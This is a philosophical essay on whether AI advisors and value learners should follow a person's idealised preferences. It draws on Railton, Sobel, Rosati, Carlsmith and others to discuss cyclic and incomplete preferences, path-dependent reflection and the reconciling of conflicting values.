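# Whether AI advisors and value learners should follow idealised preferences that may not cohere

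## Idealised preferences and three ways they can fail to cohere

Idealised preferences are the preferences a person would have after specified improvements, such as full information, more time to reflect and fewer errors of reasoning. Moral philosophers have used them to explain what is good for someone since at least Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually value, have borrowed the idea because they want an AI assistant to serve the preferences its user would have on reflection rather than the user's current ones. This proposal assumes that reflection would produce a definite set of preferences. But a person's improved preferences might contradict one another, leave the most important choices undecided, or depend on how she reflected, and then it is unclear what the assistant should do.

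### Why the improved self has to advise

The case for idealising preferences starts from the fact that people can want things by mistake. A man who thinks a glass of bleach is water wants to drink it, and an assistant that serves his present desires will hand it to him. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (who posted as crazy88) use this example in a 2012 article on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early writing on AI alignment appeared. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of idealisation to the intuitions that a person's good must have some link to what motivates her, and that her motives are better when she has the facts right. Asking what she would want if she were informed seems to respect both.

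Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets out step by step what a person needs for her preferences to count as idealised. Information about one option is little use to her without information about the alternatives, and she must be able to understand it. She may be able to learn some of it, such as how a particular film would affect her, only by experience. She also has to be instrumentally rational, picking efficient means to her ends. The idealised person therefore knows about every life open to her, can understand what she knows, has experienced those lives and makes no mistakes in pursuing her goals. None of these conditions determines what her goals should be.

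By this stage the improved person has very different needs from the actual one. In another of Muehlhauser and Williamson's examples, someone who wants to go to the cinema has a good reason to look up the session times, but her fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no desire to look them up. An assistant that copied the counterpart's desires would conclude that checking the times is worthless. In Shemmer's weightier example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and now longs to tackle a complicated problem, but this longing has very little to do with a good life for the labourer. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, which means analysing something by what would happen under a certain condition while forgetting that the condition changes the thing under analysis.

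Peter Railton designed his 1986 account to avoid the conditional fallacy, as *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains. He imagines an actual person, A, who becomes A+ by gaining unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances. Railton's question is what A+ would want A to want if he were back in A's condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. In a second paper of the same year, which Shemmer quotes, Railton says that what is good for a person is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he could look at his own position with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in his thinking or choice of means. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. The idealised Lonnie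 knows that clear liquids would help and would want the actual Lonnie to want those. The account also avoids the cinema problem, since the woman who knows the session times would still want her uninformed self to look them up.

Rosati (1995) named this family of theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and counted Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Railton among those who developed them. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, puts the idea as a question: what would my fully informed self have me pursue? An ideal advisor is therefore a person's idealised self, consulted about what it would want the actual person to want or do, not what it would want for itself. Rosati coined the name to criticise the theories, and she and others doubt that anyone could be informed enough to be such an advisor.

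### Defining a person's good and finding it out

Most of these philosophers wanted a definition. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls the general view idealizing subjectivism. It holds that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person "if and only if, and because" she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure. The "because" means that the idealised attitude makes the thing valuable, and there is no further fact for the attitude to match.

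An AI system would use the same procedure to discover what is good for a person rather than to define it. Muehlhauser and Williamson draw this distinction in discussing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, where those wishes agree. A definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, so a single bad case can refute it, while a method of discovery only needs to be accurate enough for its purpose.

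This makes things easier for whoever is designing the AI, though "I would know it if I saw it" accuracy has its own limits. Suppose several careful idealisations of the same woman disagree about how she should live. If there is some fact about her good that all of them are tracking, the designer can treat the disagreement as measurement error, much as a thermometer that reads half a degree too high is still useful because there is an actual temperature. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's "because" cannot say this, since on that view the idealised attitudes were supposed to settle what is good for her, and they have failed to do so.

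Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, statements and feedback, instead of giving it a fixed goal. In a comment below Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, Yudkowsky describes how this could involve idealisation. The AI watches a man and builds a model that predicts his decisions. If the model is accurate, it predicts that he will drink the bleach he believes is water. If the AI can also separate, inside the model, what the man ultimately values from what he believes about the world, it can replace his beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and run the decision again. Because he values water and the glass contains bleach, the corrected model predicts that he would leave the glass alone.

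The argument here depends on distinguishing between idealising preferences and making them coherent. Yudkowsky himself warns that an accurate model of human decisions would be "a highly messy structure", and that extracting a coherent utility function from it is harder than adding knowledge and letting the model run.

### What a utility function requires

A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. This makes it convenient to give to a machine, which can then look for the outcome with the highest number. Not every set of preferences has a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sets out the conditions, which are easiest to state with the symbol ≽, where X ≽ Y means that the person finds X at least as good as Y. She strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and she is indifferent between them if both hold.

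Preferences are transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together imply X ≽ Z. They are complete if, for any two options X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. A utility function u represents the person's preferences if X ≻ Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y), and options between which she is indifferent get the same number.

It is easy to see why both conditions are necessary. If she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the function would need u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X), and no number is greater than itself. If she has no view at all about X and Y, the function will still produce one, since any two numbers are either equal or unequal. When the options are finite in number, the two conditions are also sufficient. (With infinitely many options there are complete and transitive preferences that no utility function can represent.)

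### Cycles, gaps and disagreement

Preferences can fail to cohere by being cyclic, and this need not come from carelessness. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), describe an employer, borrowed from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. He adopts a rule: hire the candidate with the higher score, unless the scores differ by less than three points, in which case hire the more experienced one. To adapt their figures slightly, let the candidates have scores of 115, 117 and 119, and seven, three and zero years of experience. He prefers the 115 to the 117 on experience, the 117 to the 119 on experience, and the 119 to the 115 on intelligence. Each comparison looks sensible. Yet whichever candidate he hires, there is another he would rather have had. (A trader who knew about such a cycle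 might charge him for going round it, an arrangement that philosophers call a money pump.)

Preferences can also be incomplete, though this may not be a fault. Suppose Ana can take a research post (A), join an orchestra (B) or stay near her parents (C), and she cannot rank the post against the orchestra. She might be indifferent between them, which we can test by slightly raising the post's salary. If she was indifferent, the raise should make her prefer the post. If she still cannot rank the two, she was not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete.

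The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways and gaps that do not close at all. If Ana merely lacks information, or has not thought for long enough, she may have a ranking to discover, and idealisation is the right way to find it. But perhaps she could settle into either ranking, and nothing about her now determines which. Or perhaps the options have advantages that she cannot compare. The encyclopedia's example is someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. An AI that assumed every gap closes in exactly one way would, in the last two cases, invent an answer and report it as Ana's.

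Gaps in a person's preferences may not be irrational, even though economists and Bayesian decision theorists commonly assume completeness. Someone who has to choose one of five objects and knows which she likes best has no need to rank the other four. If the gap is between her top two options, she can take either without passing over anything she prefers, unlike the employer with cyclic preferences. More knowledge also may not always produce a ranking. Someone might know everything about pandas and pyramids and still have no rate of exchange between them, and she would misdescribe her preferences if she announced one for the sake of tidiness. So a gap could survive excellent reflection without being a mistake. Cycles have fewer defenders, since there is a strong tradition of treating transitivity as a precondition of rationality, although Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that other considerations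 sometimes outweigh it.

A machine can also easily lose the gaps in Ana's preferences. If preferences over a few options are transitive but incomplete, there is always a function that assigns numbers to the options so that every preferred option gets the higher number. But one option can have a higher number than another without being preferred to it. To keep the gaps, a system has to store many such functions and count something as Ana's preference only when all of them agree. A system that stores a single function fills in her gaps arbitrarily, and no one can tell from the numbers where it did so.

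The remaining failure is disagreement among idealised selves, which can occur even when each self's preferences are coherent. In their notes, Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an idealised agent, who has certain ideal features, from an extrapolated one, who is what the actual person would become by going through particular changes. The same person could change in many different ways. If the result of her reflection depends on the order in which she learns, experiences or considers things, it is path-dependent, and she may have several equally good candidates for ideal advisor.

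Imagine three such versions of Ana who are equally well informed and reason equally well, but who came to their knowledge by different routes. They score her options as follows.

| | Research post (A) | Orchestra (B) | Near her parents (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Self 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Self 3 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Each row is complete and transitive, and an AI could easily act on any one of them. But if the selves vote on each pair of options, their majority preferences form a cycle. Selves 1 and 3 prefer the post (A) to the orchestra (B), selves 1 and 2 prefer the orchestra to staying near her parents (C), and selves 2 and 3 prefer staying near her parents to the post, each by two votes to one. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox and have known about it since the eighteenth century.

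The cycle results from the voting rule as much as from Ana's preferences. Majority rule uses only the order of the options, so Self 3's slight preference for C over A (10 against 9) counts as much as Self 2's enormous preference for B over A. Adding up the scores gives 19 for the post, 16 for the orchestra and 12 for staying near her parents, with no cycle. If conflicts between selves cancelled out, all three options would tie, because the selves split over every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these and other methods, such as intuitive weighing and getting the parties to revise their preferences, and finds none that is plausible in all applications.

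Adding the scores requires more information than voting does. If the scores only record an order, Self 1 could have written 3, 2, 1 instead of 10, 6, 0 and meant the same thing. Decision theorists usually use gambles to give the spacing a meaning. Self 1's scores imply that she would be indifferent between the orchestra for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the research post and a 40 per cent chance of staying near her parents. This fixes the spacing within Self 1's scale, but it does not establish that a point on her scale is worth a point on Self 3's. Without some way to establish that, the totals of 19, 16 and 12 are meaningless.

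### Cyclic choices in real people

The pattern in Ana's invented selves has also been found within individual real people. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) reports an experiment in which 62 college students compared hypothetical marriage partners two at a time. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, candidate A was very intelligent, plain looking and well off; candidate B was intelligent, very good looking and poor; and candidate C was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Ranking the candidates separately by intelligence, looks and wealth gives exactly the rankings of Ana's Selves 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

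Seventeen of the 62 students made cyclical choices, all in the same direction: A over B, B over C, and C over A. May took this as evidence that they were applying something like majority rule to the criteria, picking whichever candidate was better on two out of three. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them by intelligence.

The shared direction makes it hard to attribute the cycles to random carelessness, but it does not quite rule that out. A student whose real order was A, B, C, and who made one mistake when comparing A with C, would produce the same cycle. The choices were also hypothetical, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the experiment as rather informal. May combined its results with a theoretical argument that people who judge by many criteria will tend to have cyclic preferences. He concluded that in many economic situations no utility function reflects people's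 preferences even approximately. That is a strong claim, given that nearly three quarters of the students ordered the candidates consistently.

Psychologists still dispute how often cycles of this kind are genuine. *Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter et al., 2011) reanalysed Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals was lacking. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) then used sets of lotteries designed to produce cycles, and found that for some of them a cycle was the most common pattern of choice, even after considering noise as an explanation. So cycles seem to occur in some people faced with some kinds of options, but should not be expected everywhere.

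None of these people had gone through any idealisation. But missing information doesn't explain the cycles among May's students, because the candidates had no properties beyond the ones on the page. The students who chose cyclically seem to have lacked a settled view of how much beauty is worth how much money. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that people can make such trade-offs, and are more inclined to when they notice that they are in a cycle and want to get out. This leaves open whether everyone who did so carefully would arrive at the same trade-off, or even whether one person would arrive at the same trade-off by every route.

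## Whether full information would bring a person's preferences into agreement

May's students had nothing left to learn about their imaginary marriage partners, but Ana still has a great deal to learn about research and orchestras. It is reasonable to hope that she could rank the two lives once she knew what each would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called this approach unworkable. He doubted that anyone could know all her possible lives well enough to compare them, and thought that her idealised selves might disagree even if she did.

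### Living every life in turn

Sobel held that Ana's ideal advisor could not learn from descriptions what it would be like to be a researcher, a musician, or a daughter living near her parents, and would have to live those lives herself. In the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern restates Sobel's argument as numbered premises and, like Sobel, considers two ways the advisor might do this.

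In the serial version, the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, so she doesn't have the experiences Ana would have. Ana's first season in the orchestra would frighten her partly because she would not know whether she was good enough. An advisor who remembers forty years in a laboratory, and perhaps several other musical careers, will not be frightened in the same way. She also knows too much to make the choices Ana would make, so she ends up living a different life from the one she set out to judge.

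Amnesia would make each experience genuine. Before each life the advisor forgets that she is an advisor and that she has lived any other life, and all her memories return when the last life ends. But she is then left with verdicts she reached in different lives. As a musician she thought research was dry, and as a researcher she thought playing the same symphonies for thirty years would be unbearable. To weigh these verdicts fairly, she would have to see things both ways at once. As Shemmer puts the objection, experiencing an event from one point of view excludes experiencing it from a conflicting one. He thinks the objection succeeds against Railton's account as usually stated.

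The same difficulty comes up within a single life. Ana at twenty and Ana at fifty may want different things, and idealising each may produce advisors who disagree. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. Waiting until she is old and has a lifetime of experience does not help, because the young Ana has many possible old ages, and a designer would have to choose among them.

Philosophers have replied to most of the steps in this argument. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis that Gwern summarises, denies that the advisor has to live the lives. He doubts that knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense", and thinks that a judge could assess a life from the outside if she had all the facts about it. If he is right, the advisor can skip both the serial lives and the amnesia. She would still have to decide how much a frightening but exciting first season is worth,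 and it is not obvious that more facts about the season would help her do so.

Gwern replies that Sobel demands too much, because Sobel's argument seems to require a judge who never makes a mistake, and no moral theory could supply one. Suppose someone finds a bomb that will destroy the planet if a certain computer program ever stops running. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, so any moral system might get some cases like this wrong. If we allow the advisor to make mistakes, we can also allow her to contradict herself occasionally.

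I think this reply works better if idealisation is a method of discovery than if it is a definition, because someone who uses it as a definition cannot treat contradictory verdicts as measurement error. The bomb is also a bizarre case, whereas people do ask for advice about choices like the one between a laboratory and an orchestra.

Many comparisons are easy, of course. One commenter on Gwern's post imagines Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it suffering a beating from angry baboons. Nobody needs an infallible advisor to rank those days. Another commenter suggests that when some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and some recommend another, we should accept that the lives are incomparable, much as we accept that some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. This is a sensible answer, but it gives up the hope that information would close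 the gaps in Ana's preferences. (Her selves might also vote or bargain, like members of a parliament.)

Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 master's thesis that Gwern also discusses, tries to get agreement by asking the advisor only which life in each pair feels better to live. A win earns a life two points and a tie earns one. Suppose she can't tell life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X felt better than Z. Then X gets three points, Y two and Z one, so the lives can still be ranked. Campbell argues that anyone who had exactly these experiences should rank them in roughly the same way, because how good a life feels is a fact about the life. Even if he is right, most people care about more than how their lives feel. Campbell accepts that serial killing might be the most satisfying life open to someone, and hopes that her idealised self would not want it for her.

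### Whether the advisor would be on her side

Sobel also worried that the advisor, after acquiring vastly greater powers, might find Ana's life so pathetic that she would rather Ana were dead. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, since a sufficiently powerful judge need not react as a disgusted human would. That response would be fair if the judge were a machine built from scratch, but the advisor is an improved version of Ana, so her feelings have a human origin. Gwern therefore needs to explain which of those feelings the improvements would remove.

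Railton's formula does not rule out the bad outcome either, since asking what A+ would want A to want doesn't make A+ kind. Shemmer compares A+ and A to neighbours. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that reflects John's goals and doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote her well-being, which is what Railton wanted to define. A designer who only needs a method for discovering well-being can accept some circularity, but she would still have to tell the system what goodwill towards Ana consists in.

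Rosati goes further than Sobel by asking why Ana should care about her advisor's opinion, even if the advisor means well. She argues that a person's good must have some connection with what that person cares about. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, and so may want her to stop. If she lacks empathy, she may find this wish no more compelling than a chocolate-hater would find the dessert order of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed twin. According to Shemmer, Rosati is unsure how far the argument goes. She allows that an advisor could have authority over someone without being the same person in the ordinary sense, so long as the advisor's standpoint addresses the concerns that made the person want advice.

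Gerald Beaulieu (1997) offers another way to restore the connection. He reads Rosati as objecting that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, and so leave no room for questions about what kind of person to be. He replies that her personal ideals are among her motives. If the blunt friend would like to be more considerate, the advisor's empathy serves something she already wants. This helps people whose ideals agree, but someone who admires both candour and tact begins the idealisation with those ideals in conflict.

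Rosati also gives a reason to doubt that one advisor could compare very different lives. Choosing between peach and liquorice ice cream leaves Ana's tastes as they were, but a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity would each cultivate some of her sensibilities and kill off others, and only the resulting person could fully appreciate each life. As Norlin explains the worry, an advisor who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine. Beaulieu, in Gwern's summary, thinks that a good enough memory would let the advisor appreciate both viewpoints.

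Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* adds some more practical difficulties. According to Gwern, Loeb says that learning enough could take lifetimes and that a person's judgments might keep changing as she learned more. Stopping at the science of her own day would not help, because what was good for her would then depend implausibly on what was known when she lived. Gwern answers that these are problems for people but need not be for a sufficiently powerful mind, and that the laws of physics permit minds very unlike ours. An advisor with such a mind would be possible but less like us, which makes Rosati's question about authority harder.

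It may be better to require less than full information. Norlin thinks Rosati could accept an account on which Ana's advisor knows everything Ana is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. This would also answer Sobel's complaint, quoted in Murphy (1999), that the limitations idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", since the advisor would keep more of them. However, there are many ways to know less than everything, so two such advisors could disagree simply because they had learned different things.

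### What the facts leave open

Carlsmith's 2021 essay suggests that even a person who knew everything might have conflicting preferences. He imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in the part of its memory reserved for its utility function. There would be little point in making Clippy far cleverer and better informed to find out what it values, since we could just read the entry. We could also check that the improvements had worked by seeing whether the entry had stayed the same.

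Carlsmith assumes that people have no such entry. Their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealisation has to turn them into something definite. This makes it hard to say that the process should improve Ana's beliefs and leave her values alone, as Yudkowsky's bleach example suggested. If her values are whatever idealisation produces, there is no earlier list to check them against.

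Facts can correct mistakes about means, such as drinking bleach to quench a thirst. It is much less clear how they could settle a conflict between things Ana wants for their own sake. Carlsmith appeals to an idea associated with David Hume, that a person can learn from the world how to get what she wants but not what to want. If Ana can't tell from what she knows now how much music matters compared with looking after her parents, he argues, she won't be able to tell with perfect knowledge either.

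A person could try to reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, adjusting her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit. But there are many ways to do this, and someone who prizes simple principles will reject awkward intuitions that someone else would keep. In physics, we can ask which balance between simplicity and intuition leads to true theories more often. Carlsmith considers using that balance for questions of value too, but doesn't see why we should if there is no independent truth about value for it to track.

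So a person's idealised preferences may depend on how she becomes informed. Carlsmith gives the example of an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic. Before reading it she regards it as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. Full information presumably includes the contents of the novel, so an idealised version of her has read it. A rule to ignore books that would persuade people of anything they happened to contain may not solve this problem. The same rule would count against people's attachment to their home towns, since they would have become attached to different ones if they had grown up there. It could also miss a dangerous book that persuades people because of its content.

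The order of a person's experiences can affect the values she ends up with. Suppose that Ana's concern for strangers, on a scale from 0 to 100, starts at 60. Reading the egoist novel halves it, and a month of volunteering in a hospice adds 30. If she reads the novel first, her concern falls to 30 and then returns to 60. If she volunteers first, it rises to 90 and then falls to 45. The two versions of Ana have had the same experiences but still disagree. More generally, let N(v) and H(v) be the values that a person with values v would have after reading the novel and after volunteering, respectively. The order makes no difference only if N(H(v)) = H(N(v)). Ten such experiences can come in 3,628,800 different orders, and we can't tell from the idea of full information which order is right.

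Carlsmith's galaxy Joe is a more extreme case. Anyone who knew everything would need a much bigger brain than ours, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with one the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing around tiny mirrored machines, which compute something he can't explain to ordinary Joe, except to say that it is a bit like happiness. Ordinary Joe could create either this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

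Galaxy Joe may have found something wonderful, or he may have gone wrong during his enlargement and become a very poor guide to Joe's values. By hypothesis, Joe would agree with him if his own mind were enlarged in the same way, but this is also true in the case of the altruist and the novel. There are also presumably many ways to enlarge Joe's mind, and each might produce a galaxy Joe with a different favourite world.

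### Choosing how to reflect

If the facts do not determine how to idealise Ana, perhaps her own views about how she would like to reflect can. She may wish to be calmer, more imaginative, or less influenced by her family. These are meta-preferences, or preferences about her own preferences or about how to settle conflicts among them. Yudkowsky relied on something similar when he proposed that coherent extrapolated volition should consult what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were.

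Carlsmith's first worry is that Ana's meta-preferences may conflict too. Some days she wishes she could see her choice more coolly, and some days she thinks a cool view of her parents would miss the point. Telling her to resolve this by her favourite method of reflection is circular, like telling a committee to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. Her choice of method might even depend on something irrelevant, such as the weather.

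Even if a person's desires about their own desires don't conflict with each other, it is not clear why they should override the person's other desires. Carlsmith considers a man who wants his co-worker to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire. Most of us hope that the second desire prevails, but this may be because we think it is the better one. A desire doesn't obviously have more authority because it is about another desire. The same goes for a preference for consistency. Someone who could only be consistent by giving up something she loves might reasonably decide that consistency is just one more thing she cares about, and that she cares about it less.

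Deferring to Ana's present meta-preferences also makes them immune from criticism. She might approve of a procedure and then discover that it would make her indifferent to her parents, which she could surely count against it. Other people would choose to fix their current beliefs in place forever, so deferring to their meta-preferences would stop them learning anything more. The natural reply, that they would not choose this if they were better informed, appeals to their idealised attitudes instead of their present ones.

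Using Ana's idealised attitudes to decide how to idealise her is circular, because we would need to have idealised her already. We could break the circle by accepting any procedure that she would approve of after going through it, but this test is very easy to pass. The altruist who reads the novel will be glad that she read it, and a skilled enough brainwasher could turn Ana into a paperclip maximiser who believed the brainwashing had shown her what really matters.

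It is also hard to stop partway through the idealisation. Carlsmith imagines defining what is good for him as whatever ten copies of himself would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He then asks why not a hundred copies and a billion years. A definition needs a reason to stop where it does, though in practice we could ignore this problem, because a thousand years of careful thought would be a great improvement on what we do now. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing them.

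In a comment below the essay, one reader proposes idealising people in small steps, starting with changes that nearly everyone would welcome, such as removing the threat of catastrophe, and letting each improved self choose the next step. Carlsmith agrees that this is reasonable, and I think it is the most practical suggestion in the discussion. It guards against sudden leaps to a galaxy Joe, but it does not guarantee agreement. As the same reader points out, early steps can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires, and the later steps will depend on that new balance.

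### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) had already asked the more basic question of why subjectivists, who think that our desires make things good for us, idealise those desires first. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Enoch illustrates the problem with a watch. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to clean my watch and check its battery, because there is a correct time and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. But if the time were simply whatever my watch showed, I would have no reason to clean it, because a dirty watch would also be right.

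Enoch thinks this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. They could stick to people's actual desires, which would fit the spirit of their view, but then they would have to say that many foolish things are good for people. Or they could appeal to idealised desires and get more plausible answers, but the best reason to trust those desires is that they track an independent truth about what is good, and subjectivists deny that any such truth exists. He exempts subjectivists who admit that they are revising our ordinary idea of value, an idea he thinks already assumes such a truth.

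Sobel replies that there is good reason to inform people's desires, because a desire should respond to what the option would actually be like. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though he would love it. Sobel compares idealisation to a careful ice-cream tasting. The organisers let people cleanse their palates between flavours and vary the order, so that a taster's verdict on vanilla doesn't depend on whether she has just brushed her teeth. They can do this without knowing which flavour ought to win. He also doubts that subjectivists idealise to rig the answers, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

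I find this convincing as an answer to Enoch. We don't need a hidden fact about the best flavour to see that people should taste the ice cream before choosing. But Sobel's reason covers much less than designers of value learners might want. It supports telling Ana what her options are like, but gives no particular support to making her consistent. Learning about her options could even give her more conflicts, just as the man who discovers pineapple has one more thing to want.

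The tasting also works because we can usually treat the effects of order as noise. If toothpaste makes the first flavour taste odd, the organisers can vary the order and average the results to get closer to how much each person likes each flavour. It is harder to treat the order of the novel and the hospice as noise. Averaging the two Anas' concern for strangers, 60 and 45, gives 52.5, but neither Ana has that level of concern, and we would need a reason to think it was closer to what Ana really values.

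### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Many welfare economists infer what is good for people from their choices, so they face a related problem when experiments show those choices contradicting one another. One approach is to treat the contradictions as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychology that causes errors. They see no general reason to believe such an agent exists.

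*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) presents the objection as a dilemma. If the corrected preferences are meant to be real attitudes that people already have, the claim that they are consistent has no psychological basis. If they are only the attitudes people would have under other circumstances, satisfying them may have little to do with how well people's lives go. Fumagalli quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who says that a self with a radically different brain would be "a different individual altogether". This closely resembles Rosati's doubt about the advisor's authority.

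Fumagalli's reply depends on distinguishing ideal preferences from informed ones. Ideal preferences are those a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He agrees that the critics cast doubt on theories that rely on such preferences. Informed preferences are those a person can form with accurate information and careful judgment, and they may be partly inconsistent. He argues that an economist can check whether a preference meets these conditions without making any claim about an inner agent who holds it. He also thinks satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to serve people's welfare better, because misinformed people often frustrate their own goals and people with cyclic preferences are open to money pumps.

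His main example is a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice between them varies with features of the situation that should not matter, such as how someone presents the options, they say it is indeterminate which is better for her, unless they can show that some of the choices were mistakes.

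We can apply this rule to one of May's cyclical students, who chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If he also picks A when offered all three, he never takes B when A is available, so A is unambiguously better than B. By the same reasoning, B is unambiguously better than C. Neither A nor C is unambiguously better than the other, because he takes C when those are the only two options and A when B is also available. The rule removes the cycle without requiring us to imagine a rational student inside the real one, but it does so by leaving A and C unranked.

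I think Fumagalli shows that economists can talk sensibly about informed preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. But I don't think they can guarantee that those preferences will rank every option unless they assume such an agent or make some other assumption in its place. The critics and Fumagalli could therefore both be right, and an AI advisor that relied on informed preferences would have to allow for options that those preferences don't rank.

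### The case for agreement, and how to test it

Convergence still has much in its favour. Loeb opens his paper with someone who wants to see a man hanged, but stops wanting it on learning that the man is the defence lawyer and not the accused. The order in which the person learns the facts of the case hardly matters. Much of what people want depends on beliefs like this, and wherever their underlying aims are stable, we should expect better information to bring their idealised selves into agreement.

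A person's idealised selves may disagree about some things and still agree about a lot. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his would want to fill the universe with helium, or eat as many bricks as possible. If all the plausible versions of Ana think she should leave her abusive employer, their disagreement about which job she should take next is no reason to ignore them. Carlsmith adds that people who can't agree on a voting system may still unanimously reject one that would make all of them lose horribly.

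A believer in objective value can hope for more agreement. If there is an independent truth about what is good for Ana, and careful reflection tends to find it, then different routes of reflection should lead to the same conclusion. But this assumes that there is a true answer to her question. It might be true that she would waste a great talent by giving up music, and true that her parents need her, without there being any further truth about which matters more. Her idealised selves would then agree on every truth and still have no basis for deciding what to do.

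Whether people's values would converge is partly an empirical question, as Carlsmith says in reply to another comment. He guesses that where individuals ended up would depend a fair amount on where they started. To find out, we could give people with similar values the same books, arguments and experiences in different orders, and see whether they ended up closer together than our two Anas did after the novel and the hospice. It would mean more if they moved towards the same view after studying the routes the others had taken. Being happy with where they ended up would not be enough, since Carlsmith's brainwashed paperclip maximiser is happy too.

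We would also have to check that the view was stable. In the invented example, if both Anas kept alternating between the novel and the hospice, the effect of which came first would gradually disappear. After many rounds, an experimenter who compared them just after each had left the hospice would find both at about 60 and might conclude that they had converged. But just after rereading the novel, both would be at about 30. They would agree at every stage, though neither would have a settled opinion.

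Nobody can take both routes from the same starting point, which limits such an experiment. A person who tries both remembers the first while she is on the second, which is Sobel's problem with the serial advisor again. Researchers can instead assign different people to different orders and compare the groups, but two groups can have the same average even if the order changed everyone in them, provided that the changes cancelled out. An AI with an accurate model of Ana could run the model along each route from the same starting point. This would be the most direct test available, although the model would have to be accurate about how she would change in circumstances she had never been in. Experiments that show people their own inconsistent choices address a much smaller question, but they involve real people and at least reveal whether people want to resolve a conflict once they have seen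 it.

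## Building one consistent set of values from an inconsistent person

Suppose researchers modelled Ana along every route of reflection and her idealised selves still disagreed. An AI managing her affairs would still have to choose. If the university wants an answer about the research post by Friday and the AI sends none, it has turned the post down for her. Some writers therefore treat reconciliation as the last stage of idealisation. The AI would improve Ana's beliefs, find the conflicts that remained, and resolve them into one consistent set of values to act on.

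### Why an AI might need a consistent ranking

One reason to build a consistent set of values is that, without one, the order in which options appear can decide the outcome. One of the students with cyclical preferences in May's study chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose a matchmaking AI introduces him to two candidates, keeps the one he prefers, and then introduces the third. If he meets A and B first, he chooses A, then C over A. If he meets B and C first, he chooses B, then A over B. If he meets A and C first, he chooses C, then B over C. In each case, he ends up marrying the candidate he meets last.

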